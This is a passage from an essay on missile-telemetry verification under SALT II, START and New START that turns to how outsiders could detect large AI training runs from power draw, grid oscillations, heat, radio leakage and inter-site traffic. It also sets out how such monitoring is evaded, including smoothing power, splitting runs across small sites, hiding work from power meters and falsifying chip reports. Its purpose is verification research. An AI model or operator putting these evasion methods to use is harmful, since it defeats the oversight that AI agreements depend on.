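The argument about the instrument package could in principle have answered both American charges. Suppose the SS-13's throw-weight is 100 units and the SS-25's is 150, of which the reentry vehicle makes up 45 per cent, or 67.5 units. If 45 of the 150 units were test instruments, a deployed SS-25 would have a throw-weight of 105 units, just within the 5 per cent rule, and the reentry vehicle would make up 64 per cent of it. But the instruments would have to be 30 per cent of the test missile's throw-weight. If they were only 10 per cent, or 15 units, the reentry vehicle would be exactly half of the remaining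 135. The throw-weight would still be 35 per cent above the American figure for the SS-13, so the Soviet argument would also require that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight.

In 1983 the Soviets had made a different argument about the package. According to the Federation, they implied that the reentry vehicle seemed too light because they had flown a lighter package of instruments in its place. This would have answered the charge that the vehicle was too light, but strengthened the charge that the missile's throw-weight was too large. In the example, the rest of the payload weighs 82.5 units, so the real vehicle would have to weigh at least as much. The total throw-weight would then be at least 165 units, 65 per cent more than the SS-13's.

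Some American officials had expected the Soviets to argue that the SS-25 fell under the looser weight rule for missiles without an aiming device, because the SS-13 had none. The Soviets never made that argument, and they could hardly have done so after Akhromeyev said that the SS-13 had a guidance device.

Outside experts disagreed about the strength of the Soviet case. The staff of the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported SALT, said the administration's case would be weak until the administration explained why it excluded some devices on the SS-13 but included the instruments on the SS-25. Researchers at Stanford, whom Everard also quotes, saw a small chance that the SS-25 fitted within the limit. They thought that a literal reading of the treaty favoured the Soviets and a common-sense reading favoured the Americans. Secretary of State George Shultz conceded on television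 that there were questions about whether the missile fitted the treaty's language "in a purely technical sense".

The Soviet Union could have settled much of this dispute by disclosing the weights of a missile it had designed twenty years earlier. In the 1970s, when the United States suspected it of building forbidden silos, it had supplied information showing that the silos did not hold missiles, as Miller recalled in *Salt Shakers*. This time it disclosed nothing, and the United States, as far as outsiders could tell, simply demanded that it end the programme.

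### The later figures

The Soviets eventually supplied the weights for another treaty, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which included a table of throw-weights for every missile type. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the two sides treated the initial figures for existing types as agreed and recorded them to the nearest 50 kg. The table lists the SS-13 at 600 kg and the SS-25 at 1,000 kg.

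By those figures, the SS-25's throw-weight was 1.67 times the SS-13's, though rounding could put the true ratio between about 1.56 and 1.78. The American estimate of 50 per cent was therefore, if anything, slightly too low. If the SS-13's throw-weight was 600 kg, the 5 per cent limit allowed the SS-25 no more than 630 kg. START did not measure throw-weight exactly as SALT II did, but the difference in method would have to be very large to explain the other 370 kg. The administration was almost certainly right that the SS-25 was a second new type. The figures do not settle the charge about the reentry vehicle, because they don't show how much of the 1,000 kg it accounted for.

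Duffy, a compliance specialist whom Everard cites, thought the violation had little military importance. The SS-25 mattered, in Duffy's view, because it was mobile and therefore hard to destroy, and the extra throw-weight added little. If the reentry vehicle made up 45 per cent of the throw-weight, two would take up 90 per cent, and Duffy doubted that the Soviets had a release device light enough to fit in what remained.

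But the worry about extra warheads had some basis. According to the Federation's data sheet, the Soviets later tested the SS-25 at least once with four warheads, and may have tried it with two in 1991, before abandoning the idea. These tests would have required lighter warheads than the one the Americans observed.

### Reagan ends the arrangement

On 10 June 1985 Reagan announced that the United States would continue to observe SALT II for the time being. He called the SS-25 a violation that the Soviets could not correct, and reserved the right to respond with a second new type of American ICBM, as Miller reported in *Salt Shakers*. The United States was already developing one, a small single-warhead missile called Midgetman. Officials told the Washington Post that this work did not break the treaty, because the missile was still far from its first flight.

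The Soviets put their first regiment of SS-25s on duty in July 1985. That autumn Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger officially confirmed the deployment and called it an "unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. By June 1986 he counted 72 of the missiles.

Reagan had said he would judge the Soviets by whether they corrected their violations, reversed their military build-up and negotiated seriously about reductions. On 27 May 1986, the date given in his directive, he announced that they had not met these conditions and that American decisions about strategic forces would no longer follow the SALT limits. In the directive, which the State Department has published, he gave Soviet violations as the primary reason.

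The Commission held a special session in July at Moscow's request. The Americans promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, unless the threat changed significantly. They again invited the Soviets to join in mutual restraint until the two sides agreed on reductions, but the Soviets declined. In a later letter to Congress, published by the American Presidency Project, Reagan argued that the Soviets would not necessarily expand their forces much more without SALT II than with it, because those forces were already very large.

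The United States stayed within the limits until 28 November 1986, when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles. That bomber pushed its combined total of such bombers and launchers for MIRVed missiles past the ceiling of 1,320.

The administration's next compliance findings, early in 1987, left out SALT II because neither government was still bound by it. Reagan complained in the same directive that Soviet encryption still made missile programmes hard to monitor. He could no longer call it a violation, because no agreement limited the encryption of telemetry from ICBM tests.

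## How START replaced interception with exchanged recordings

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, required the United States and the Soviet Union to broadcast their missile-test data unencrypted. Afterwards, each side had to give the other its own recordings of its tests and the information needed to read them. These rules, agreed five years after Reagan dropped the SALT limits, were almost as strict as the total ban on encryption that Carter's officials had wanted in 1977.

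By then the Soviet government had also dropped its old objection to inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first to give American and Soviet inspectors broad access to each other's territory, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. START provided for twelve kinds of inspection, but some of its limits depended on how a missile performs in flight, which inspectors can't learn by examining it on the ground.

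### What START needed from test flights

START capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed ICBMs and SLBMs at 3,600 tonnes. In September 1990 the Soviet total was 6,626 tonnes, according to a US government commentary that FAS reprinted as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. The Soviets therefore had to cut their total by 46 per cent, while the American total of 2,361 tonnes was already below the cap.

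Test flights also determined how many warheads each new type of missile counted as carrying. As under SALT II, a practice release of a warhead counted as a real one. START also set a minimum count, to prevent a government from testing a missile with one warhead and later loading it with several. In most cases, a new type counted as carrying at least as many warheads as would fit into 40 per cent of its throw-weight, based on the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it. For example, if a new missile had a throw-weight of 1,200 kg and flew with a single 200 kg vehicle, 40 per cent of its throw-weight would be 480 kg. Two such vehicles would fit within that, so every missile of that type would count as carrying two warheads.

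### From launch to complaint

Each side notified the other of its flight tests, partly to help the other collect the telemetry. In 1979, Senator Glenn had wanted advance notice of Soviet tests, but State Department officials expected Moscow to refuse.

The testing side had to take measurements on board during the flight and broadcast all of them. Article X of the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* bans any activity that "denies full access to telemetric information". It lists encryption, jamming, narrow beams and encapsulation, the methods that had worried American officials in the early 1980s. The testing side still decided what to measure, but it could not fly a missile that transmitted nothing in order to avoid handing over a tape.

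The testing side then recorded the signal by any method it chose. It could merge recordings of the same part of the flight from several of its ground stations, provided that nothing was lost. It had to deliver the tapes through diplomatic channels within 65 days of the flight, according to the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, as amended through 2002. Each tape came with a summary that listed the missile type, the date, the recorder's speed and the broadcast frequencies, and explained any gaps where possible.

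To make the tapes playable, each side had to demonstrate its playback equipment and let the other acquire it. A side that planned to switch to a different kind of tape or player had to demonstrate it at least 30 days before the first flight that used it.

The recipients also needed to know how the data were arranged. A digital telemetry signal is a long string of bits, which engineers group into words and then into frames. Suppose a missile sends 50 frames a second, each with 100 words of 8 bits, for a total of 40,000 bits a second. The 17th word of every frame might give the second stage's acceleration, while the 18th alternates between a temperature and a battery voltage. A reader who doesn't know where each frame begins can't separate these channels. START required the testing side to explain this arrangement, including the pattern of bits that marked the start of a frame.

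It did not have to say what every channel measured. It had to name channels, and supply the factors for converting their readings into physical units, only where analysts needed them to work out three things:

- the acceleration of the stages and the releasing device
- the times at which these separated
- the times of the commands to separate reentry vehicles, and of their actual release.

Any other channel could be identified by just a number and its position in the frame, so an analyst who wanted the chamber pressure would still have had to work out which trace showed it, as Brandwein's colleagues did in the 1960s.

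The testing side also supplied an acceleration profile of the whole flight up to the last release. It had to be accurate to a tenth of a metre per second squared, with at least five values a second. In the earlier example of a two-stage missile, the second stage's acceleration rises from 1.5 g to about 5.25 g, and the weight left at burnout is 0.40 of the propellant burned. Errors of a tenth of a metre per second squared in both readings would shift that ratio only to between 0.395 and 0.405. Engineers with no relevant measurements still had to provide a profile based on their best estimates.

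Even a perfect profile gives only proportions. START therefore required each side to declare its missiles' throw-weights and exhibit a missile of each type, to let the other side's inspectors check the declared characteristics. Before these exhibitions, American analysts had argued for years over the size of the SS-8.

If a tape was incomplete or too poor to process, the recipient could complain formally. The other side then had 45 days to explain the fault or, if possible, send a new copy. If that did not settle the complaint, the recipient could take it to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's counterpart to the Standing Consultative Commission.

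### Why the broadcast still mattered

The testing side had to broadcast its telemetry as well as hand over its tapes. A government that supplied only tapes could have edited them first. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, another American government commentary, explains that broadcasts from a reentry vehicle helped the other side confirm that a tape was authentic. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the flight, because American listeners could compare their own recordings with the Soviet tape.

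The tapes also covered the start of the flight, before the missile rose above the horizon of the American ground stations. This part would have been the easiest for the Soviets to falsify, but the false data would have had to join smoothly with what the Americans had recorded themselves.

### What START settled and what it left open

SALT II had banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and in the 1980s the two governments deadlocked over which channels that covered. Under START, encrypting the data from a stage was a violation whether or not American analysts could manage without the data. Nobody had to judge how much the encryption impeded verification, and the United States did not have to reveal what it could learn from radar or satellites.

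The Protocol named the acceleration channels and the separation times, which were obvious data to want. It did not reveal which of them the Americans could not obtain by other means, the secret they had protected in 1983.

The Soviets gave up the express right to encrypt that they had won in SALT II, and with it the claim that the Americans had no right to guidance data. The United States accepted the same duties for its own missiles. A government could still hide a quantity by not measuring it, but that would have hampered its own engineers, who would have lacked the measurement too.

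### The exceptions

Each side could encrypt or encapsulate some data on up to eleven test flights a year, and a flight that used both methods counted twice. At most four of the eleven could involve any one type of missile that had flown with a device for releasing reentry vehicles. The exceptions covered only the front section of the missile, which includes the reentry vehicles.

Engineers were allowed to encapsulate data only for the part of reentry when the vehicle could not transmit, and where possible they had to broadcast the measurements from before and after that period. The United States, which had complained about Soviet capsules, needed an exception for its own capsules on the Minuteman II, whose reentry vehicles recorded data throughout the flight and transmitted none. A redesign would have been difficult and costly.

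START allowed a government to encrypt telemetry from flights of retired missile types, and from two flights a year of one type still in service. It could not switch to another type until it had retired the first. Even on these flights, it could encrypt only data about the front section, and only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile.

START also barred a reentry vehicle from broadcasting anything about the missile's stages or the device that releases the vehicle. Without this rule, engineers could have sent fuel-flow readings through the reentry vehicle's transmitter and encrypted them as though they were reentry data.

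### Fifteen years of tapes

On 29 July 1991, two days before signing START, the two sides promised as a gesture of goodwill to stop all encryption and jamming on missile tests from 120 days after signature. The promise was to last a year at most. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and START did not take effect until December 1994.

The exchange then ran until START expired on 5 December 2009. The NSA processed the Russian tapes on Russian machines, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Special Topics*. In 2017 the foundation helped transfer three of these large machines to the National Cryptologic Museum. One of them, for SLBM telemetry, had been built for use on a ship.

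The two sides extended the deadline for delivering tapes from 50 days to 65, and the deadline for answering a complaint from 30 days to 45. They added annexes on spare parts, maintenance and training. They also agreed that the summary of a tape need not describe the encrypted portions, which suggests that at least one side was using the exception that allowed encryption or planned to.

The U.S. State Department's *Annex 3 to the Telemetry Protocol* barred each government from publishing the other's recordings without the other's agreement. Outsiders therefore can't judge how complete the tapes were or how serious the complaints became. The Congressional Research Service reported that most analysts thought the exchange had helped both countries understand each other's missiles better, and that it may have prevented some worst-case estimates.

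### New START: one launch a year

When the two countries negotiated a successor treaty in 2009 and 2010, Russia did not want to continue the exchange. It was developing new missiles, while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so equal rules would have given the Americans more new information. The United States insisted on keeping some exchange. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, said during the talks that the dispute was delaying it. In January 2010 Obama's national security adviser, General Jones, and the country's top military officer, Admiral Mullen, visited Moscow, and the two sides began to settle the matter, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Americans gave up a general ban on encryption, and the Russians agreed to exchange data from a small number of launches.

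Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. Inspectors counted the reentry vehicles mounted on deployed missiles, and the number of warheads a missile had carried in tests no longer determined how many it counted for. The treaty also did not limit throw-weight. None of its limits therefore required anyone to analyse a test flight.

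The exchange survived in a much weaker form, which the table compares with START's.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | All, apart from the exceptions | An equal number for each side, at most five a year |
| Encryption of data from the stages | Never | On any launch not offered for exchange |
| Part of the flight | All of it | From first-stage ignition until the releasing device gets the command to separate |
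| Channels identified by name | Acceleration, separations, releases | The separation command only |
| Acceleration profile | Yes | No |
| Delivery | Within 65 days of the flight | Within 60 days of a yearly decision about the previous year's launches |

The Bilateral Consultative Commission handled New START's business. A set of its accords, beginning with *Agreement Number 1* (2012), determines which part of the flight the exchanged recordings cover. They stop just before the missile starts to release its reentry vehicles, the phase that had mattered most for counting warheads under START.

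The two sides settled on exchanging recordings of one launch each per year. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* appears in almost identical words for every year from 2012 to 2019. The data could be old by the time they arrived. The commission made its decision on 2018 launches on 11 April 2019, so the recording of a missile flown in January 2018 was not due until June 2019, 17 months after the flight.

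### The Senate and the critics

Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, warned in November 2009 that the end of START would make the United States "lose a significant source of information" about Russian forces. In the Senate debate on New START, some critics doubted that the new monitoring rules could confirm Russian compliance, and others thought the rules would reveal too much to Russia. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that the new treaty's verification provisions should have been at least as thorough as START's.

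Defense Secretary Robert Gates had already said at the press conference announcing New START that "we don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center argued that the purposes telemetry had served under START no longer existed under New START, and that the exchange was now a bonus for transparency. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010.

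Gates's argument was sound on the treaty's limits, but it did not address Kyl's worry about losing knowledge of Russian missiles in general. If Russia put three warheads on a missile that could carry ten, the missile counted as three warheads, and an inspector would find three. START's data would have helped show that it could carry seven more.

The Daily Signal, the Heritage Foundation's news site, later objected that one launch a year was too few, and that Moscow would probably hand over data on ageing missiles and encrypt the tests of new ones. The rules allowed this because each government could decide before a flight whether to let the other side read the telemetry. According to the treaty's telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a government had to announce the broadcast frequencies of any launch it might offer for exchange and leave the signal open. On every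 other launch it could use "any method of denying access" to the data.

### Suspension and expiry

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In early 2021 Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. FAS's *The Aftermath* reports that Russia stopped exchanging data, notifications and telemetry, and that the United States did the same in response.

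Putin offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year, but President Trump turned him down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

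On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), published in December, says there are still no negotiations in any format.

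As of early December 2026, the United States and Russia exchange no telemetry, and no treaty stops either country from encrypting all its telemetry. New START's ban on interfering with the other side's national technical means has also lapsed. The United States still has the recordings and notes it received under START. The Congressional Research Service expected these to stay useful for as long as Russia kept the missiles it had deployed by 2009, but they contain nothing about missiles that Russia first tested after 2009.

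## What an AI training run gives off that outsiders could detect

The United States could intercept Soviet telemetry because Soviet missiles had to send it by radio. Engineers who train an AI model also take measurements constantly, but the data usually travel by cable between machines in the same building.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Chips process enormous amounts of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, a little at each step so that it predicts the text better. Engineers mainly track the loss, a measure of how badly the model still predicts. The curve of the loss over time is the nearest counterpart to a missile's acceleration trace. To get this curve, an outsider would have to break into the company's network or recruit an employee.

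Only by-products of a training run leave the building. The chips use electricity, heat up and give off weak radio waves, and when several sites share a run, data pass between them. These are more like the glow of a rocket's exhaust, which infrared sensors can see from space whether or not the missile transmits, than like telemetry, because nobody designed them to carry measurements.

### Electricity use

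Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt (MW) data centre that their company, Meta, equipped with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and the power grid, puts training campuses at 300 to 10,000 MW and reports that some sites of 2,000 MW are already partly running.

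An electricity company can't overlook a customer of this size, but a foreign government would have more trouble getting the usage figures. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest obtaining the grid's data by espionage or placing instruments that measure activity on the grid. They think analysts could then use a site's energy use to roughly estimate how many operations (single additions or multiplications) its chips had performed.

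Meta's planners calculated that 108,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, could run on the same 150 MW. That is about 1.39 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the networks and supporting equipment, so 100,000 H100s would draw about 139 MW.

Suppose an observer sees a site draw a steady 139 MW for 100 days and believes that it holds H100s, which would mean about 100,000 of them. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, so 100,000 can perform 10²⁰. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the site can't have performed more than about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they achieve 35 per cent of their peak, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶. That would be a large run, about three times the 10²⁶ operations above which a US executive order temporarily required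 companies to report models (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*).

The answer changes if the site holds newer chips. By Meta's projections, a GB200 does 2.4 times as much training work as an H100, and 86,000 of them fit into 150 MW. The same electricity then supports 1.9 times as much training, equivalent to about 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations on H100s. How the operator runs the chips also matters, though less. Meta expected that lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would cut its performance by only 5 per cent. Cooling also takes a larger share of the power in summer.

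The observer's more serious problem is that the chips may be training several models, or none. The table lists some activities that could produce the same reading.

| What the site did during the 100 days | Operations in its largest training run |
|---|---|
| One training run on H100s | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| One training run on GB200s | Equivalent to 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Ten equal runs on H100s, one after another | 3 × 10²⁵ |
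| Half the H100s trained one model, the rest did other work | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Answered users' requests with finished models | None |
| Ran weather or physics simulations | None |
| Shared one run on H100s with a second site of the same size | 6 × 10²⁶ |

Serving users usually takes less power per chip than training, so a site that only served users would need more chips to draw 139 MW, but nobody could tell the number of chips from the total power. A power reading gives the actual amount of energy used, but not what the operator used it for. By contrast, the acceleration curve in Soviet telemetry gave analysts a missile's proportions, and they needed one actual weight to work out the rest.

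Even the link between energy use and the number of operations is loose, because the energy per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues found that on an A100, a chip older than the H100, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because long number formats take more energy than short ones. Among 16-bit operations alone it varied by a factor of two, depending largely on the values the chip was multiplying.

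They then considered an operator who declares some of the work and hides the rest from an inspector with a perfect power meter. In the worst case, the inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in the declared format. This assumes that every unknown simultaneously takes the value that suits the operator best, which may be impossible. But the researchers constructed a schedule that matched the expected energy and still hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. If that fraction held for the site in the example, it would come to 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the entire training run. The figure fell to 0.059 only when the inspector had a good deal of other help, such as being able to rerun the declared work.

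### The rhythm of chips working in step

Large models are usually trained on thousands of chips. Each chip works on its own share of the data, then stops to combine its results with the others' before the next step. A step often takes about a second, and power use falls during the pause. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) shows this pattern in a small cluster of eight H100 servers training a model with 70 billion parameters. Their power use forms a square wave, with regular drops on all eight.

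Estimates of the drop at large sites differ. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a figure of about 30 per cent, taken from earlier research. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power use of data centres, gives a drop of 80 to 95 per cent within a fraction of a second for large clusters. At the 139 MW site, the swing would be about 40 MW by the first figure and up to 130 MW by the second. The body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid has warned of swings of hundreds of megawatts, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*.

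Grid companies already own instruments fast enough to record the power oscillations from AI training. Their ordinary control systems take a reading every one to five seconds, which is too slow, but most transmission companies also have phasor measurement units, which typically report 30 to 120 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Department of Energy, found that these units are well suited to slow oscillations, including those from training steps, which usually repeat every one to ten seconds.

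The units are less reliable for faster oscillations. In October 2024, the power use of a large cryptocurrency-mining site in Texas oscillated by 50 MW about 23 times a second. A unit that reported 30 times a second showed a swing of only 25 MW, about 7.5 times a second, because an oscillation sampled too slowly looks like a slower one. Since the site was mining cryptocurrency, a strong, regular swing does not prove that a site is training AI. The instruments were also located where the site joined the grid, and a sensor farther away would pick up the swings of every other large customer too.

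The companies best placed to record the rhythm want data-center operators to get rid of it, because it can set off larger grid oscillations and damage generators. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has proposed that a large customer's demand should not repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a similar 10 MW cap from Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, on oscillations between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second. Even the smaller estimate for the 139 MW site, a swing of about 40 MW, is about four times ERCOT's proposed limit.

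Operators have begun to comply. Meta runs extra computations that do nothing useful when its chips would otherwise pause. On a cluster that filled a whole site, Ardestani and colleagues found that this removed the training pulses completely and slowed the real work by less than 3 per cent. An outsider would then see a high, steady load. The pulses may therefore disappear from many of the largest runs even if nobody is trying to hide them, but the total energy use will remain visible.

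### Telling training from other work

Recordings made close to a chip distinguish training from other work well. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current supplied to a single H200, the successor to the H100, while it trained models, answered requests and did work unrelated to AI. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 models and 25 kinds of other work. A program sorted the recordings into the three groups with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been given before. The most recognizable moment was the update at the end of each training step, when the chip changes the model's parameters, which it does not do when answering requests.

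This method requires a sensor inside the data centre, next to the chip, so the operator has to let someone install it. Chips also report their own power use and temperature. Gargiulo and Kulp summarize a study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that used these reports to recognize training with about 98 per cent accuracy, though accuracy fell to about 43 per cent in the hardest disguised case. The operator controls the software that the reports pass through and could falsify them, as Soviet engineers could in principle have sent false telemetry.

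A meter on the cable supplying a whole site is more practical, but it measures the combined load of every chip and takes far fewer readings. To test whether that would be enough, Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power use of a site mostly training one model, and of the same site mostly answering requests. Requests arrive irregularly and the chips regroup them at every step, so serving users should not produce a steady rhythm. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also predicts that serving users will cause smaller fluctuations than training.

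The rhythm of training is hard to find because it drifts. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheated component or a congested network changes the length of each step. A test that looked for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of the simulated runs when the rhythm was steady, 59 per cent when it drifted slightly, and 23 per cent when it drifted more. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from passive sonar. They cut five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and searched for a peak that moved only gradually from one piece to the next. This detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, while mistaking the serving site for a training site 1 per cent of the time. The meter needed to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second.

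With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, a site that never trained anything would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from many periods before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. With the most effective hiding method they tried, 13 per cent of runs escaped detection for a whole day, but in a small experiment that method needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same loss.

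These results come from simulations. The simulation of training follows published measurements of chips and data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of serving users themselves and had no recordings to check it against, so it has a weaker basis. Few outsiders could do better at present because, as *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* points out, nobody can confirm a real facility's signature without data that owners keep private.

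The test also detects only a regular schedule. Some groups of servers that only read users' prompts work in regular cycles, as do computers that process large batches of requests overnight. The chips' own power controls can also produce a slow oscillation. A site allowed to train small models would have the same kind of rhythm as one secretly training a large model, so the observer would have to judge the size from the energy estimate. The rhythm also doesn't show what the model is learning, because a model trained on ordinary text and one trained on material about weapons could have steps of the same length.

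### Heat and buildings seen from orbit

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a site that draws 139 MW must remove about 139 MW of heat through fans, chillers or cooling towers. Satellites can photograph both the cooling equipment and its heat. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images especially promising because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask. They added that commercial satellites can see details smaller than a metre, enough to identify specialized cooling units. Construction takes months and is visible throughout. Meta's 150 MW site, for example, consists of five buildings of about 30 MW each.

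Satellites observe all this from hundreds of kilometres away without help from anyone on the ground, so satellite imagery is the only one of these methods that clearly resembles national technical means. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that covert data centres may be difficult to detect, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

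A satellite image can show that a building exists, when it began to operate and roughly how much power it could use. Cooling equipment warms and cools too slowly to follow a one-second cycle, so an infrared image can't reveal the rhythm of training. Satellite images can therefore show how many buildings there are but not what the chips inside are doing, much as they could show closed missile silos in the 1970s but not what was inside. None of these three studies tests its conclusions on an actual training run, so it is unclear how accurately an outsider could estimate a site's power from its heat.

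Outsiders can at least check heat and electricity use against each other. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, a facility that looks like an ordinary building may still stand out because of its power use, and vice versa.

### Radio leakage from the chips

Every chip emits faint electromagnetic signals as it works, and researchers have shown that these contain information about the computation. *Kraken* (2026) reports measurements of a consumer graphics card from a metre away, through glass. Xiao, Feng and colleagues measured signals from up to six metres away, even through walls, in work for a 2026 security conference. They reconstructed much of the architecture (the number, kind and size of layers) of models running on five types of consumer card.

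This is more than anyone could learn from a power meter or a satellite, since it concerns the design of the model itself. It also travels the shortest distance of all the traces. At one kilometre the signal would be nearly 28,000 times weaker than at six metres, even with nothing in the way. The CIA's station at Kabkan recorded missiles from about 1,000 km away, but those missiles carried transmitters designed to be received on the ground.

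In the laboratory work, Xiao and colleagues also observed cards answering requests with finished models, not training new ones. A training hall contains tens of thousands of chips that all radiate at similar frequencies inside metal racks, and someone outside the fence would have to separate one chip's leakage from all the rest. The results give companies reason to worry about intruders and about equipment installed inside the building, but they have little bearing on monitoring from abroad.

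### Runs spread over several sites

The chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, but as *How to Catch a GPU* notes, this traffic normally stays on the site's internal network, where outsiders can't see it. When two or more sites train one model, some of the traffic has to travel between them. An eavesdropper on the line could record how much data passed and when, even if the company encrypted the contents.

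The amount of traffic between sites depends on how often they combine their results. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and each sends the other two bytes per parameter after every one-second step. The line would have to carry 16 terabits a second in each direction. If they combined results only every hundredth step, it would need to carry an average of 160 gigabits a second. That is a fifth of the internal network capacity per chip at Meta's site, so it might not stand out among a large company's other traffic.

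*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes how one job spread over several campuses imposes the same cycle of power demand on each one's connection to the grid. By comparing the readings, a grid operator could find out that two distant sites were probably working on the same job, which neither reading would show alone. But if the sites combine results only rarely, each can run at its own pace, which weakens the shared cycle and reduces the traffic between them.

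Spreading a run out also makes each site less conspicuous. Split equally among 20 sites, the run in the example would need only 5,000 H100s and about 7 MW at each. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Below 10 MW, data centres are also harder to tell apart from large hospitals, cold-storage warehouses and other customers that use power around the clock. Scher and Thiergart also use 5,000 chips as their example of a site that could join others in a large run. This possibility is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres.

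## Whether an AI agreement could protect or replace such signals

SALT II protected signals that each side was already collecting. START also required each side to hand over its own recordings. Researchers have proposed versions of both for AI, some in considerable detail, but as of early December 2026 no government appears to have publicly proposed a non-interference clause for AI.

### Keeping data centres visible

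In a SALT-style agreement, each government would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide data centres from them. Wasil and colleagues think that commitments like those in START on non-interference and data exchange could make satellite monitoring more effective. They also list ways to evade such monitoring, such as building a data centre underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water. A clause on concealment could explicitly forbid these methods.

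Negotiators would also have to decide which kinds of collection to protect. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an illustrative treaty against artificial superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans), written by people who stress that they are not policymakers. Unlike SALT I, it defines national technical means. The definition covers satellites, aircraft, signals, thermal images and "cyber" capabilities, which presumably include breaking into computer networks. Few governments could promise to tolerate this, because an intruder who can read a company's training logs may also be able to copy its models.

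A non-interference clause would help less with monitoring electricity use. A government can take pictures with its own satellites, but the grid company has the best power readings, and a foreign government can get them only by spying or asking. A useful clause would have to grant access to those records, as START did for telemetry.

Meta smooths its power use with extra computations to protect the grid, but these also hide the rhythm of training. SALT I banned only deliberate concealment and exempted existing construction practices. If an AI agreement exempted smoothing in the same way, observers could no longer see the rhythm, but banning smoothing would expose the grid to the power swings.

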